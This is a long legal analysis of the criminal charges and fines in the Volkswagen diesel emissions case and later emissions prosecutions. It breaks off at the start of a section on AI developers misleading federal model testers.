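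The Supreme Court gave the word "jurisdiction" in the false-statement law a broad meaning in *United States v. Rodgers* (1984). Larry Rodgers told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped, and later told the Secret Service that she was involved in a plot to kill the president. In fact, she had left him. The lower courts dismissed the charges because neither agency could make a binding decision about his claims. The Supreme Court unanimously held that an agency doesn't need that power. It has jurisdiction over any matter it has the authority to deal with, except those on the fringes of its business.

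In *United States v. Yermian*, decided the same year, the court held that prosecutors need not prove that the defendant knew his lie concerned a federal matter. Esmail Yermian had lied on a security form that his employer, a defense contractor, passed on to the government. The rule is more favorable to prosecutors than the one for conspiracies to defraud the United States. Conspiracy charges failed in *Licciardi* and *Mendez* because prosecutors could not show that the defendants were aiming at a federal agency.

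**Materiality.** The Justice Department's *False Statements, Concealment* reproduces the version of § 1001 in force before October 1996, in which only the concealment clause used the word "material". Congress then added the word to the other two clauses. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the trial judge had told jurors that the defendant's false statements on federal housing loan forms were material, leaving them to decide only the other elements. The Supreme Court unanimously held that materiality is an element of the crime, so the Constitution requires the jury to decide it. An agency's staff can testify that they would have refused the approval, but the judge can't treat that testimony as settling whether the statement was material.

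**Unsworn and voluntary statements.** A false statement can violate Section 1001 even if the speaker was not under oath and did not have to answer. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), federal agents visited a union officer at home and asked whether he had taken cash or gifts from a company whose workers the union represented. He could have declined the interview, but he falsely answered no. Several appeals courts had made an exception for simple denials of guilt, but the Supreme Court found no basis for it in the statute's text and upheld his conviction.

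The Clean Air Act's false-document clause does not cover what Volkswagen employees told EPA officials in person, so § 1001 is the natural charge for those statements.

### Answers that are true but misleading

People who mislead regulators often avoid outright lies. The leading case on whether that is enough to escape a charge is *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a perjury case. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. That was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for several years. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out his conviction, reasoning that the lawyer should have noticed that Bronston hadn't answered the question and asked again.

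At least two federal appeals courts accept literal truth as a defense to a § 1001 charge, even though a regulator in a meeting has less opportunity to cross-examine than a lawyer in a courtroom. Some lawyers had thought § 1001 was stricter. Federal Tax Crimes (2025), a blog by the writer of a textbook on tax procedure, explains that the book used to cite a 1965 Fifth Circuit decision for the view that a literally true but misleading statement could violate § 1001. But in *United States v. Moses* (1996), the same court refused to uphold a § 1001 conviction for a statement that was "true on its face", and the blog's author has corrected the book. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., also treats literal truth as a complete defense.

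The Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025) supports that view, although it interprets a related statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1014, which covers false statements meant to influence certain financial institutions and agencies. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation became responsible for collecting the debt, and its loan servicer sent him a bill for about $269,000, including interest. He called to dispute it and said that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of his first loan. The lower courts upheld his conviction because they found the statement at least misleading. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning because section 1014 forbids a "false statement", and a misleading statement can be true. The government's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that a surgeon who says "I've done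 a hundred of these surgeries" tells the truth even if 99 of the patients died.

The ruling is narrower than it sounds because a jury must judge truth in context. Justice Samuel Alito gave the example of a girl who eats twelve cookies and, when her mother asks if she ate all of them, says "I ate three." Her answer is false in that conversation because it means that she ate only three. Thompson conceded that his statement would have been false if he had been asked whether he had borrowed $269,000. The court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether a jury could find the statement false. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought a jury obviously could, since the jurors had convicted Thompson after the trial judge told them to convict only if the statements were false.

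Suppose an EPA official asks whether a diesel meets the nitrogen oxide limit, and an engineer answers that it passed the federal test comfortably. If the car has a defeat device, that answer is true but misleading, and *Bronston* gives the engineer a reasonable defense. If the official asks whether the car performs the same way on the road, the same answer looks much more like a false "yes". Regulators make prosecution easier by asking specific questions, as CARB did in 2014 and 2015 when it questioned Volkswagen in steadily greater detail.

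A false-statement charge can depend on a person's exact words. On September 3, 2015, a Volkswagen supervisor met CARB and EPA officials and admitted that the smaller diesels had a defeat device, "while creating the false impression that he had been unaware" of it, according to the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's plea agreement. To charge him under the false-statement clause, prosecutors would need to show what he said. He lied if he claimed not to have known, but he may not have made a statement at all if he only acted surprised.

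*When Is Misleading Not False*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that *Thompson* is explicitly limited to § 1014 but may affect cases under other false-statement laws. Prosecutors have some room to distinguish *Thompson* in § 1001 cases because that section has wider wording. It covers "fraudulent" statements as well as false ones, and lawyers have long understood fraud to include half-truths. It also has the separate clause on concealment. In its archived manual *Concealment--Failure to Disclose*, the Justice Department took the position that § 1001 covers half-truths "if there is a duty to speak the truth".

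### When silence is a crime

The concealment clause is the obvious basis for charging a company that hides software, but it has strict limits. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), the D.C. Circuit reversed the convictions of David Safavian, who was chief of staff at the General Services Administration, the agency that manages federal property. Before going on a golfing trip to Scotland and London with the lobbyist Jack Abramoff in 2002, Safavian asked the agency's ethics lawyers whether he could accept the free flight and told them that Abramoff had no business before the agency. He did not tell them, or the inspector general who later investigated the trip, that he had been helping Abramoff with inquiries about two of the agency's properties.

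Both sides agreed that concealment is a crime only if the defendant had a legal duty to disclose. Prosecutors argued that this duty came from the general ethical principles for federal employees, and that anyone who starts answering the government's questions must reveal everything relevant. The court rejected both arguments. The principles were too vague for anyone to know from them what to disclose, and asking for ethics advice was voluntary. Lawyers routinely tell clients to answer truthfully and volunteer nothing, and the court did not think § 1001 required people to "choose between saying everything and saying nothing". A duty must come from a requirement to disclose specific information, such as one in a statute, a regulation or a government form.

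Even when there is a duty to disclose, an omission is not enough by itself, because the statute requires a "trick, scheme, or device". The court noted that the trial judge had wrongly allowed the jury to convict for any knowing omission designed to deceive. It also doubted that a false statement alone could be a trick, which is one reason to charge an ordinary lie under the false-statement clause instead.

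Safavian had also told investigators that Abramoff had no business with the agency. He claimed to have meant this as contracting specialists do, who say that someone does business with an agency only once it awards a contract. The court vacated the remaining convictions because the trial judge had stopped an expert from explaining that usage to the jury, but a second jury convicted Safavian that December. An engineer accused of lying about a "test mode" or an "auxiliary device" could also claim to have used the term in its technical sense, but the defense would succeed only if jurors believed him.

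A later case in the same city reached a different result on the duty to disclose. Prosecutors accused Gregory Craig, a former White House counsel, of hiding the extent of his publicity work for Ukraine from the Justice Department. He too argued that his communications with the government were voluntary. The trial judge in *USA vs Gregory Craig* let the concealment charge proceed, ruling that Craig had notice of a duty to disclose because the law requires foreign agents to register on a form with specific questions about their public relations activities. A jury acquitted him in 2019, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Law Journal Newsletters' *Less Isn't Always More* (2019) treated the case as a warning to companies that voluntarily report their own misconduct to an agency, and advised them to check their submissions for anything they might have a legal duty to include.

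The two rulings are easier to reconcile than that commentary suggests, because whether the defendant spoke voluntarily mattered less than whether a rule already required the information. Both defendants chose to speak to the government, but only Craig was dealing with a law that specified what someone in his position had to reveal.

Volkswagen would have had a duty to disclose, because EPA required its applications to list every auxiliary emission control device. In November 2015 Audi's representatives admitted to EPA that the larger diesels had at least three auxiliary emission control devices that the company had never disclosed, and conceded that one of them was a defeat device. A prosecutor relying on the omission would have to show only that the company had to disclose each device and that the information could have influenced EPA, not that each device met the legal definition of a defeat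 device.

### Why Volkswagen's plea relied on the Clean Air Act instead

Prosecutors could have listed a § 1001 violation among the objects of Volkswagen's conspiracy, but they chose the Clean Air Act's own false-statement clause, section 113(c)(2)(A). They gave no reason in the plea agreement, though the elements they listed there suggest several.

Most importantly, the clause expressly covers omissions, such as Volkswagen's failure to mention its software. Prosecutors do not need to prove a trick or scheme. They also do not need to find a duty to disclose elsewhere, because the clause applies only to documents that the act already requires.

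The clause also lets prosecutors charge the omission without arguing over whether a statement was literally true. A defense lawyer could call the signed "information and belief" statement in Volkswagen's applications an opinion. The person who signed might also have known nothing about the software, since the company's US engineering office in Michigan prepared the applications. Neither defense looks strong, because the statement was made on behalf of the whole Volkswagen Group and supervisors in Germany knew the truth.

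The state of mind for the Clean Air Act felony is also easier to prove, and prosecutors gave up nothing by choosing it. It carries up to two years in prison and § 1001 carries up to five, but conspiracy to commit either one has a five-year maximum. The difference matters even less for a company, which cannot go to prison.

Section 1001 is still useful for lies outside the required paperwork. In 2019, prosecutors indicted Emanuele Palma, a Fiat Chrysler engineering manager, under the Clean Air Act for the diesel certification documents and under § 1001 for what he allegedly told federal investigators.

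### The label on the engine

Volkswagen had to deceive customs officers as well as EPA. An importer must tell US Customs and Border Protection whether a vehicle has a valid certificate of conformity, and Volkswagen did so with an emissions label on each engine stating that the car conformed to EPA and CARB regulations. Volkswagen employees knew that this was false and that customs would not have admitted the cars if the company had told the truth.

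Those facts satisfied each element of 18 U.S.C. § 542, which carries up to two years in prison:

1. Someone imported merchandise. Volkswagen brought in diesel cars from 2009 to 2015.
2. The defendant entered the merchandise into US commerce.
3. It did so "by means of a false statement" that it knew was false. The label was the statement.
4. The statement was material to the entry. Without a claim to be covered by a valid certificate, the cars could not come in.

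The statute applies even if the lie costs the government no customs duties. The charge against Volkswagen did not depend on unpaid duty, and a label about nitrogen oxides has no obvious effect on what an importer owes.

One false application to EPA can lead to many of these offenses. A manufacturer that obtained a certificate by hiding a defeat device then labels every car covered by it as compliant. Customs officers do not test the cars' emissions, so each shipment enters the country on the same false claim. Each entry is potentially a new crime with its own limitation period, so a car that arrived in 2015 could support a charge even if the company had lied to EPA many years earlier. Prosecutors covered all of Volkswagen's imports in a single count, though.

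The charge covers only imported goods, so it did not apply to the diesel Passats that Volkswagen assembled in Tennessee and sold with false labels. An American manufacturer that built all its cars in the United States would not face this charge for them, even if it told EPA the same lies.

Courts disagree about whether importing something "by means of" a false statement requires proof that the goods would not have entered without it. *United States v. An Antique Platter of Gold* (2d Cir. 1999) was a forfeiture case about an ancient gold bowl from Sicily that the collector Michael Steinhardt had bought for about $1 million. The customs forms listed its country of origin as Switzerland and its value as $250,000. Steinhardt argued that the government had to prove customs would have stopped the bowl if the forms had been accurate. The Second Circuit held that it was enough that a reasonable customs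 official would have considered the false information significant. The First and Third Circuits also reject a strict causal test, while other courts have read rulings from the Fifth and Ninth Circuits as requiring one.

The result in Volkswagen's case would be the same under either test, because the company admitted it could not have imported the cars if it had disclosed the truth. The difference would matter for a lesser falsehood, such as a label naming the wrong emission-control part on a car that meets the standards. Customs might want to know about the error, but it would probably let the car in once someone corrected the label.

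**Smuggling.** Section 545 of the same title is a much heavier charge, with a maximum of 20 years in prison. Its first paragraph covers smuggling goods or passing false documents through customs with intent to defraud the United States. The second covers anyone who "fraudulently or knowingly" imports goods "contrary to law", or who buys, sells or conceals them after importation knowing they were imported illegally. The second paragraph can therefore apply to a dealer who later sells the goods, while § 542 is aimed at the person who brings them in. Prosecutors included smuggling among the aims of the conspiracy that the truck and engine maker Hino admitted in 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Hino Motors Ltd* (2025).

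Courts disagree about when an import is "contrary to law". This matters in emissions cases because the Clean Air Act forbids importing a vehicle without a certificate, but the penalty is civil. In *United States v. Mitchell* (1994), which involved hunting trophies from Pakistan, the Fourth Circuit held that breaking an agency's regulations could make an import contrary to law. In *United States v. Alghazouli* (2008), a case about smuggled Freon, the Ninth Circuit held that a regulation counts only if a statute makes breaking it a crime. The Freon rules passed that test because they belong to the part of the Clean Air Act on the ozone layer, which has criminal penalties, but EPA's vehicle regulations would not pass it.

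The act itself, not just its regulations, bans importing uncertified vehicles, so a prosecutor in the Ninth Circuit could still argue that such an import is contrary to law. Relying on the false label is safer, because importing goods by a false statement is a crime under § 542 and so should be contrary to law under either court's reading. But this would let a prosecutor turn a two-year offense into a 20-year one just by charging it under § 545, and a defendant would have good reason to object.

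The Justice Department made customs cases a higher priority in 2025. In May, Matthew Galeotti, then head of its Criminal Division, named trade and customs fraud, including tariff evasion, among the main targets for prosecuting corporate crime. The department also began offering rewards to whistleblowers who report it. In August, it set up a Trade Fraud Task Force with the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees customs.

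The policy mainly concerns importers who misstate the value, type or origin of their goods to avoid tariffs. A false emissions label is a different kind of lie, but prosecutors would charge it under the same statutes. Customs investigators now have more reason to examine import documents closely.

### Destroying the evidence

Volkswagen's obstruction charge arose from conduct over about a month in 2015, after an employee had told CARB about the software but before the public knew. The company's American subsidiary prepared a litigation hold, which tells employees to preserve documents that might be needed in a legal case. On August 26, its lawyers sent the text to an in-house lawyer at the Wolfsburg headquarters, whom the plea agreement calls Attorney A.

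The next day Attorney A met engineers to discuss the defeat device, told them a hold was imminent and said they should check their documents. Several understood this as advice to delete documents before the hold. He said much the same at another meeting on August 31. After the hold took effect on September 1, at least two employees asked an outside engineering company to delete its copies. On September 3 a supervisor obtained a hard drive containing other supervisors' emails, and later asked his assistant to throw it away. In all, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

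Prosecutors charged the destruction of records under 18 U.S.C. § 1512(c). The elements in the plea agreement match its first paragraph, which applies to anyone who "corruptly" alters, destroys, mutilates or conceals a record, intending to impair its integrity or availability for use in an official proceeding. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The company's recovery of the files was not a defense, because the paragraph also covers attempts and depends on what the employees intended.

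An official proceeding includes one before a federal court, a grand jury or a federal agency. It need not have begun when someone destroys evidence, but the person must have had one in mind. The Supreme Court explained why in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). As the energy company Enron collapsed, its accountants at Andersen urged staff to follow the firm's document retention policy, which meant shredding large numbers of Enron papers. The court unanimously reversed Andersen's conviction under a neighboring part of § 1512. Companies legitimately destroy old documents every day, and the trial judge had allowed jurors to convict without finding that Andersen's employees knew they were doing wrong or had any particular proceeding in mind.

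Attorney A's advice to "check" documents resembles Andersen's reminders about its policy, since neither was an open order to destroy evidence. But the litigation hold made the case against Volkswagen much easier to prove than the one against Andersen. A company issues a hold because it expects a legal proceeding, and the employees deleted files before the hold could take effect. Volkswagen admitted that they did so to protect the company and themselves from "the legal consequences of their actions".

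The company also admitted an earlier incident that prosecutors left out of this count. In July 2012 engineers used a document to explain to two supervisors how the defeat device worked, and each supervisor told them to destroy the document. Because nobody outside the company was asking questions yet, prosecutors would have found it hard to show that the supervisors had a particular proceeding in mind, although they plainly wanted to hide the software.

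### What *Fischer* narrowed

The second paragraph of § 1512(c) applies to anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" an official proceeding. Read alone, it could cover almost any interference, and prosecutors used it against hundreds of people who entered the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that prosecutors must show the defendant impaired, or tried to impair, the availability or integrity of records, documents, objects or other things used in the proceeding. The Court read the paragraph narrowly because it follows one about destroying records.

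The ruling left the first paragraph alone, so prosecutors could bring the same charge against Volkswagen today. The second paragraph still covers some lies, because the court accepted that it applies to creating false evidence. But prosecutors can no longer treat general stonewalling as a 20-year felony. For example, a company that delays an agency's hearing by sending unprepared witnesses would not be covered, because it has not damaged any evidence.

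*Fischer* also did not change 18 U.S.C. § 1519, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Prosecutors did not use § 1519 against Volkswagen, although it would have covered the deletion of files at least as well as the statute they used.

| | § 1512(c)(1) | § 1519 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Altering, destroying, mutilating or concealing a record or object | The same, and also falsifying a record or making a false entry in it |
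| What the defendant meant to affect | An official proceeding | An investigation or the "proper administration of any matter" within a federal agency's jurisdiction |
| State of mind | Corruptly, with intent to impair the record's use in the proceeding | Knowingly, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence |
| Maximum | 20 years | 20 years |

Because § 1519 covers false entries as well as the destruction of records, prosecutors can use it against lies told long before an investigation begins. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Saffarinia* (2024) shows how broadly the statute applies. Eghbal Saffarinia was a senior official in the inspector general's office of the federal housing department and controlled its technology contracts. Each year he had to list most debts above $10,000 on a financial disclosure form. He left out an $80,000 loan from a friend whose company was winning work from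 his office, and a $90,000 loan from a neighbor. Prosecutors charged the omissions as false statements under § 1001 and as obstruction under § 1519. A jury convicted him on all seven counts, and the judge sentenced him to a year and a day.

Saffarinia argued that § 1519 could not apply because officials reviewed the forms routinely, with no investigation under way or expected. In *Marinello v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court had held that a law against obstructing the "due administration" of the tax code did not cover the ordinary processing of tax returns. The D.C. Circuit refused to read § 1519 the same way, citing the statute's broader wording and a Senate report stating that Congress wanted to eliminate distinctions between formal proceedings and "less formal government inquiries".

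That reading seems to cover a false application for a certificate of conformity. The application is a document, EPA's review of it is a matter within the agency's jurisdiction, and the company intends to influence the decision. The same omission would then carry up to two years in prison under the Clean Air Act and up to 20 under § 1519.

A court might well hesitate before going that far. The Supreme Court already narrowed § 1519 in *Yates v. United States* (2015), after prosecutors used it against a fisherman who had thrown undersized fish overboard. The Court held that a "tangible object" under the statute must be something that records or preserves information. In *Fischer*, it showed the same reluctance to let a broad phrase turn lesser offenses into 20-year felonies. The decision in Saffarinia's case also quoted the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Fischer*, which the Supreme Court overturned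 six weeks later, though the quotation was not essential to the result. *Yates* would not help a carmaker, because an application for a certificate is a document in the ordinary sense. A carmaker's better argument would be the one from *Marinello*, that Congress did not mean to punish a false answer on a routine form ten times as severely as the statute written for that form does.

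## Why prosecutors combined the charges, and what each added to the penalty

Volkswagen's plea agreement gives the Justice Department's reasons for the sentence but not for its choice of charges. The evidence on that choice comes from officials' public statements and from what each statute allowed prosecutors to do.

Prosecutors combined the charges mainly because of the gap in Title II, which meant they had to charge the deception to get a conviction. The evidence that they reasoned this way comes from the Wall Street Journal's 2015 report, not an official statement, but the law supports this explanation.

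The gap doesn't explain why prosecutors charged several kinds of deception, since the Clean Air Act's false-document felony already covered the company's applications. Officials came closest to giving a reason when the court sentenced Volkswagen in April 2017. In the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*, the acting US attorney in Detroit described a scheme "to defeat U.S. environmental standards and cheat U.S. consumers". The acting head of the Criminal Division said the sentence vindicated the rights of those consumers. Buyers were treated as victims only under the wire fraud object, and the import charge was the only one that covered the lies to customs.

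Naming buyers as victims in the charges also gives them legal rights. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. FCA*, which is addressed to owners of Fiat Chrysler diesels, the Crime Victims' Rights Act protects only victims of the crimes that prosecutors charge. Those victims can speak at sentencing and confer with prosecutors. The charge against Boeing did not name the families of those killed in the crashes as victims, so they had to win those rights in court.

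Two further reasons are inferences. One is that prosecutors can prove a lie from documents, without measuring how much each vehicle pollutes. According to the US Department of Justice's *Hino Motors, a Toyota Subsidiary, Agrees to Plead Guilty*, Hino, a Japanese truck and engine maker, admitted that its engineers had altered emissions data and reported results for tests they never ran. EPA discovered the problem by testing Hino's engines itself, but prosecutors could prove the fraud from the company's own records, because an invented test result is false whatever the engine emits.

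Adding charges can also expose individuals to a longer prison sentence, a threat that doesn't apply to companies. Prosecutors charged three Fiat Chrysler managers with a separate conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years, far more than the false-document felony or a § 371 conspiracy. This did not necessarily lead to a long sentence. Emanuele Palma, one of the three, pleaded guilty in 2023, and the court sentenced him to one day, which he had already served.

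### How prosecutors calculated $2.8 billion

For a company, the fraud charges mattered most because they tied the fine to money. Federal judges must consult the sentencing guidelines, though they don't have to follow them. For many corporate crimes, the guidelines start with a base fine and multiply it according to how blameworthy the company was. The U.S. Department of Justice set out these steps in Volkswagen's plea agreement:

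| Step | How prosecutors reached it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offense level | 7 for fraud, plus 30 for a loss above $550 million, 2 for more than 10 victims and 2 for conduct abroad | 41 |
| Base fine | The loss that Volkswagen caused, after a 50% reduction for litigation risk | $8.54 billion |
| Culpability score | 5 to start, plus 5 for the company's size and senior involvement and 3 for obstruction, minus 2 for cooperation | 11 |
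| Fine range | Base fine multiplied by 2 to 4 | $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion |
| Discount | About 20% off the minimum, for cooperation | About $13.8 billion |
| Credit | $11 billion for settlements with consumers and a fund to reduce nitrogen oxide pollution | $2.8 billion |

An exact 20% discount would have produced a fine of about $2.67 billion. The agreed figure implies a discount of 19.2%, so the two sides probably rounded the fine near the end of the calculation. Volkswagen did not accept the analysis but promised not to contest it. The range is therefore the prosecutors' estimate, which no opposing lawyer challenged in court.

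The loss figure had by far the largest effect. Before the 50% reduction, it was about $17.1 billion, or roughly $29,000 for each of the 585,000 vehicles. That is close to the $28,000 average price in the Federal Trade Commission's complaint, so prosecutors seem to have counted the full price of every car as a loss. The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* with IAV, a German engineering firm that helped develop the defeat device, similarly bases the loss on Volkswagen's revenue from the cars.

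The notes to the fraud guideline support this approach. If a seller obtains a required government approval by fraud, the loss includes everything the buyers paid, with no credit for what the goods were worth. Volkswagen could still have argued that this was absurd for cars people had driven happily for years, which may be one reason prosecutors gave up half the figure.

The offense level of 41, in contrast, had no effect on Volkswagen's fine. The guidelines set the base fine at the greatest of the company's gain, the loss it caused, and an amount from a table of offense levels. The IAV agreement lists the table amount for level 41 as $72.5 million. With Volkswagen's multipliers, that would have produced a range of only $145 million to $290 million.

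For the same reason, recent changes to the guidelines would make little difference in a case of this size. The US Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raises the loss thresholds to account for inflation, effective November 1, 2026. The law firm Steptoe expects lower sentences in many financial cases. The thresholds affect the offense level, but a company whose base fine is the loss itself would still start from that loss.

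### What each count contributed

Count one brought the fraud guideline and the buyers' money into the penalty calculation. Its maximum fine was $500,000 or twice the gain or loss, whichever was greater. Count three, the import charge, had the same maximum, so it gave prosecutors a second basis for a fine in the billions.

The plea agreement lists a maximum of only $500,000 for count two, obstruction. But destroying documents had a much larger effect because it added three points to the culpability score. Without them, the score would have been 8 and the minimum multiplier 1.6, making the minimum fine about $13.7 billion. The same 20% discount would have reduced that to $10.9 billion, less than the $11 billion credit. By this arithmetic the deleted files account for the entire fine, although prosecutors would surely have negotiated a smaller credit rather than accept no fine.

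The guidelines add those points whenever a company willfully obstructs the investigation of its offense, whether or not prosecutors charge the obstruction separately, so prosecutors didn't need count two to add them. The count did add a conviction for obstruction to Volkswagen's record.

### A case under the Clean Air Act alone

If prosecutors had charged only the Clean Air Act's false-document felony, the maximum fine could have been just as high, because the act leaves the fine to the general federal criminal code. Under 18 U.S.C. § 3571, a company convicted of a felony, whether for fraud or an environmental crime, faces a fine of up to $500,000 per count or, under subsection (d), twice the gain or loss from the offense.

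The US Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) applies its corporate fine formula only to the offenses listed in § 8C2.1, which include fraud but not environmental offenses. The manual's index assigns Clean Air Act crimes to the environmental guidelines, so on Clean Air Act charges alone, the judge would have chosen a fine by weighing general factors such as the seriousness of the offense. A fine of $2.8 billion would still have been legally possible, but prosecutors would not have had a $17.1 billion minimum from which to negotiate.

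Without the wire fraud charge, prosecutors would also have had more trouble proving the loss. In *Southern Union Company v. United States* (2012), a case about illegally stored mercury, the Supreme Court held that a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. So at a trial, prosecutors would have had to prove the gain or loss to a jury before seeking more than $500,000 per count. The buyers' payments are already part of the crime in wire fraud, but if the charge were sending a false document to EPA, Volkswagen could have argued that any loss to buyers came from the advertising rather than the document. Subsection (d) also lets a judge skip the calculation if it would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing.

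The defraud clause falls between the two. Its guideline is on the § 8C2.1 list, so the formula applies even when prosecutors name no buyer as a victim, but the starting figure may be smaller. Boeing's 2021 fine was $243.6 million, the amount it admitted saving, whereas Volkswagen's calculation began with what buyers had paid for the cars.

Charging wire fraud or smuggling can also allow forfeiture, in which a court orders a defendant to give up the proceeds of its crime. Federal law permits forfeiture for many offenses, including several environmental crimes, but not for Clean Air Act violations. Volkswagen's plea agreement did not include forfeiture, but forfeiture was the largest part of the criminal penalty in two later emissions cases.

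### The later cases

Prosecutors used the same core charge against IAV, Fiat Chrysler's American company (FCA US) and Hino, but combined the allegations against each company into a single conspiracy count. The engine maker Cummins settled a comparable case without a criminal charge.

| Company | Outcome | Criminal fine | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen (2017) | Guilty plea to three counts | $2.8 billion | $1.5 billion civil settlement; three years' probation and an independent monitor |
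| IAV (2019) | Guilty plea to one conspiracy count with three objects | $35 million | Two years' probation and an independent monitor |
| FCA US (2022) | Guilty plea to one conspiracy count with the same three objects | $96.1 million | $203.6 million forfeiture; three years' probation; earlier $515 million civil settlement |
| Hino (2025) | Guilty plea to one conspiracy count with five objects | $521.76 million | $1.087 billion forfeiture; five years' probation with a ban on importing its diesel engines; $525 million civil penalty |
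| Cummins (2024) | Civil settlement | None | $1.675 billion civil penalty |

The formula produced a fine far beyond what IAV could pay. Even if prosecutors had used the table amount and a low culpability score of 4, the range would have been $58 million to $116 million. They agreed to $35 million because a larger fine might have put the firm out of business. IAV itself took no money from car buyers, but it could still be guilty of conspiring to commit wire fraud because the scheme obtained money for Volkswagen.

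The US Department of Justice's *FCA US LLC Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy* describes more than 100,000 diesel Jeeps and Ram pickups that produced less nitrogen oxide during federal tests than on the road. FCA US called one of its methods "cycle beating" and sold the engines as "clean EcoDiesel". It had settled the civil claims three years earlier, according to The National's *Fiat Chrysler's US unit to pay $300m fine after pleading guilty* (2022), so a civil settlement does not rule out later criminal charges.

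**Hino.** The Justice Department charged Hino with conspiring to defraud EPA, defraud the federal highway safety agency, violate the Clean Air Act, and commit wire fraud and smuggling. The charge included the highway safety agency because Hino had also falsified carbon dioxide data, which produced false fuel consumption figures. The smuggling part of the charge fits the import ban particularly well, since the company's American business depended on engines it made in Japan.

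Officials valued the Hino case at more than $1.6 billion, the sum of the fine and the forfeiture. The company may pay much less than that beyond what it owes in the civil cases, because its payments under the civil settlements and a class action count toward the forfeiture. The civil penalty, recall, pollution-reduction projects and payments to California total about $978 million, excluding the class action, so if all of that counts, the forfeiture will require little extra money.

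These convictions also imposed new duties. Volkswagen and IAV had to report any evidence that they had made false or misleading statements to regulators, and at the end of the term their chief executives and finance chiefs had to certify that the companies had done so. Under the agreements, each certification counts as a material statement to the federal government under § 1001, so a company that hid another defeat device would risk a new felony charge for the false certification alone.

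### What separated criminal cases from civil ones

The size of the violation does not explain why Cummins avoided charges. The government alleged that about 630,000 Ram pickups with Cummins engines had defeat devices, more vehicles than in the Volkswagen case, and that another 330,000 had undisclosed emission control devices. Cummins's civil penalty was the largest ever under the Clean Air Act but came to only about $1,700 per truck. Volkswagen's fine and civil settlement together came to about $7,400 per vehicle, and Hino's fine and civil penalty to about $9,500 per engine. The comparison is rough because the vehicles differed in price and pollution.

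Physical harm does not explain why Volkswagen had to plead guilty either. Motor Authority contrasted the plea with General Motors' 2015 deferred prosecution agreement, which covered ignition switches linked to 124 deaths and required no guilty plea. Toyota had received a similar agreement in 2014 after concealing information about cars that accelerated suddenly.

Evidence of deliberate deception is a better explanation. Volkswagen's supervisors had ordered the software, people at FCA US had talked of "cycle beating", and Hino's engineers had made up data. Cummins said it had seen no evidence that anyone had acted in bad faith, and it did not admit wrongdoing. But most of what is known about the other companies' intent comes from admissions in their guilty pleas, and civil settlements usually don't include such admissions. The public record does not show whether prosecutors lacked evidence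 against Cummins or decided not to use it.

A company's response to the investigation also affects the outcome. The department cited FCA US's failure to disclose its conduct promptly and its inadequate remedial action, but gave it credit for cooperating. Volkswagen did not disclose its conduct voluntarily either, and its employees destroyed evidence. Cummins responded much better than Volkswagen. It announced a review of its certifications in 2019, although this was not quite voluntary disclosure because it followed talks with EPA and CARB.

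### Did prosecutors punish what Congress had left civil?

Congress chose civil penalties for selling cars with defeat devices. But a carmaker that knowingly sells such cars almost always has to hide the device when it applies for a certificate, and prosecutors can use that lie to bring criminal charges over conduct that Congress decided not to make a crime.

The best reply is that Congress made lying a crime too. False statements to the federal government were already a felony when Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, and in 1990 Congress increased the act's own penalty for false documents. The distinction also matters in practice, because a manufacturer that misreads the rules in good faith and sells a noncompliant car owes civil penalties but has not committed fraud. The same is true of one that openly sells cars without certificates. Volkswagen's crime also required a decision to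 deceive the people who were entitled to know the truth.

Volkswagen's criminal fine and civil settlement came to $4.3 billion, while the theoretical maximum in civil penalties was over $14 billion, so the fraud charges did not make the company pay more than Congress had allowed. The charges did bring a felony record, probation and a monitor, and prosecutors could not have obtained a conviction through a civil case.

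The objection is stronger when it concerns the severity of the possible punishment. Congress set a maximum sentence of two years for lying in a Clean Air Act document, but the same application can support a wire fraud charge that carries up to 20 years and a fine based on the full price of every car. If other courts follow the Texas judge who dismissed the wire fraud counts in the tax shelter case, they could limit prosecutors to the more specific crime, and lying to EPA would still be illegal.

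Adam Gustafson, who later supported ending the tampering prosecutions, supported the Hino case when he was acting head of the Justice Department's environment division. In EPA's *Court Sentences Hino Motors Ltd., a Toyota Subsidiary* (2025), he said the department was committed to "prosecuting fraud and enforcing our Clean Air Act emissions standards". Jeffrey Hall, who later halted tampering cases at EPA, said that companies that fabricate data to appear compliant "deserve punishment".

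## Misleading federal bodies that test AI models

Unlike a carmaker, an AI developer does not have to apply to a federal agency before it releases a new product. It shows its models to federal testers voluntarily. If it misled those testers, prosecutors could not bring several of the charges they used against Volkswagen, but they could still use the general false-statement statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, and the defraud clause of the conspiracy statute.

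### What developers tell the government

The main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order, signed by President Trump, that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. CAISI's official name then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its agreements with developers predate the change.

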